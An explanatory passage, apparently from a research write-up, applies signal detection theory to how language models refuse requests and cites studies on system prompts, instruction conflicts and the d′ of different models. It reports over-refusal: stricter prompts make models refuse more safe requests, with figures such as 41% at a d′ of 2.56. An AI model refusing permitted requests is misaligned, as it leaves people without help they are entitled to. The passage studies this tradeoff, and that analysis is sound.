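A separate analysis of about 2.4 million replies distinguished the different kinds of reply and included requests that tested conflicts between instructions. Prompts to ask clarifying questions raised the share of replies that did so from 32% to 47%, and refusal prompts raised refusals from 16% to 21%. None of the prompts came close to guaranteeing the intended behaviour, but many of the requests did not call for it, so these modest increases are not necessarily failures.

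### What a stricter prompt can achieve

On the signal detection account, a system prompt mainly sets a default level of caution. Stricter wording can make a model refuse unsafe requests more reliably, closer to a hard constraint, but the model then refuses more safe requests too. It could refuse every unsafe request only by refusing all requests, because the bell curves for safe and unsafe requests overlap and extend indefinitely.

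The better a model distinguishes unsafe requests from safe ones, the fewer safe ones it has to refuse. At a d′ of 2.56, refusing 99% of unsafe requests means refusing 41% of safe ones, but at a d′ of 4 it means refusing only about 5%. Since d′ varied far more between models than between prompts, a developer who needs something close to a constraint should probably choose a model with a higher d′ before writing a stricter prompt.

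A prompt that reliably increased correct refusals without increasing false ones, on new requests and in most models, would refute this account. Gupta and Tanwisuth did not find one, but reasoning might have helped, and they switched it off for one of the Qwen models and set it low for the three frontier models. Kariyappa and Suh found that Gemma could spot almost every conflict between instructions when asked to look for one, so a prompt that makes a model examine each request before answering might improve its discrimination.
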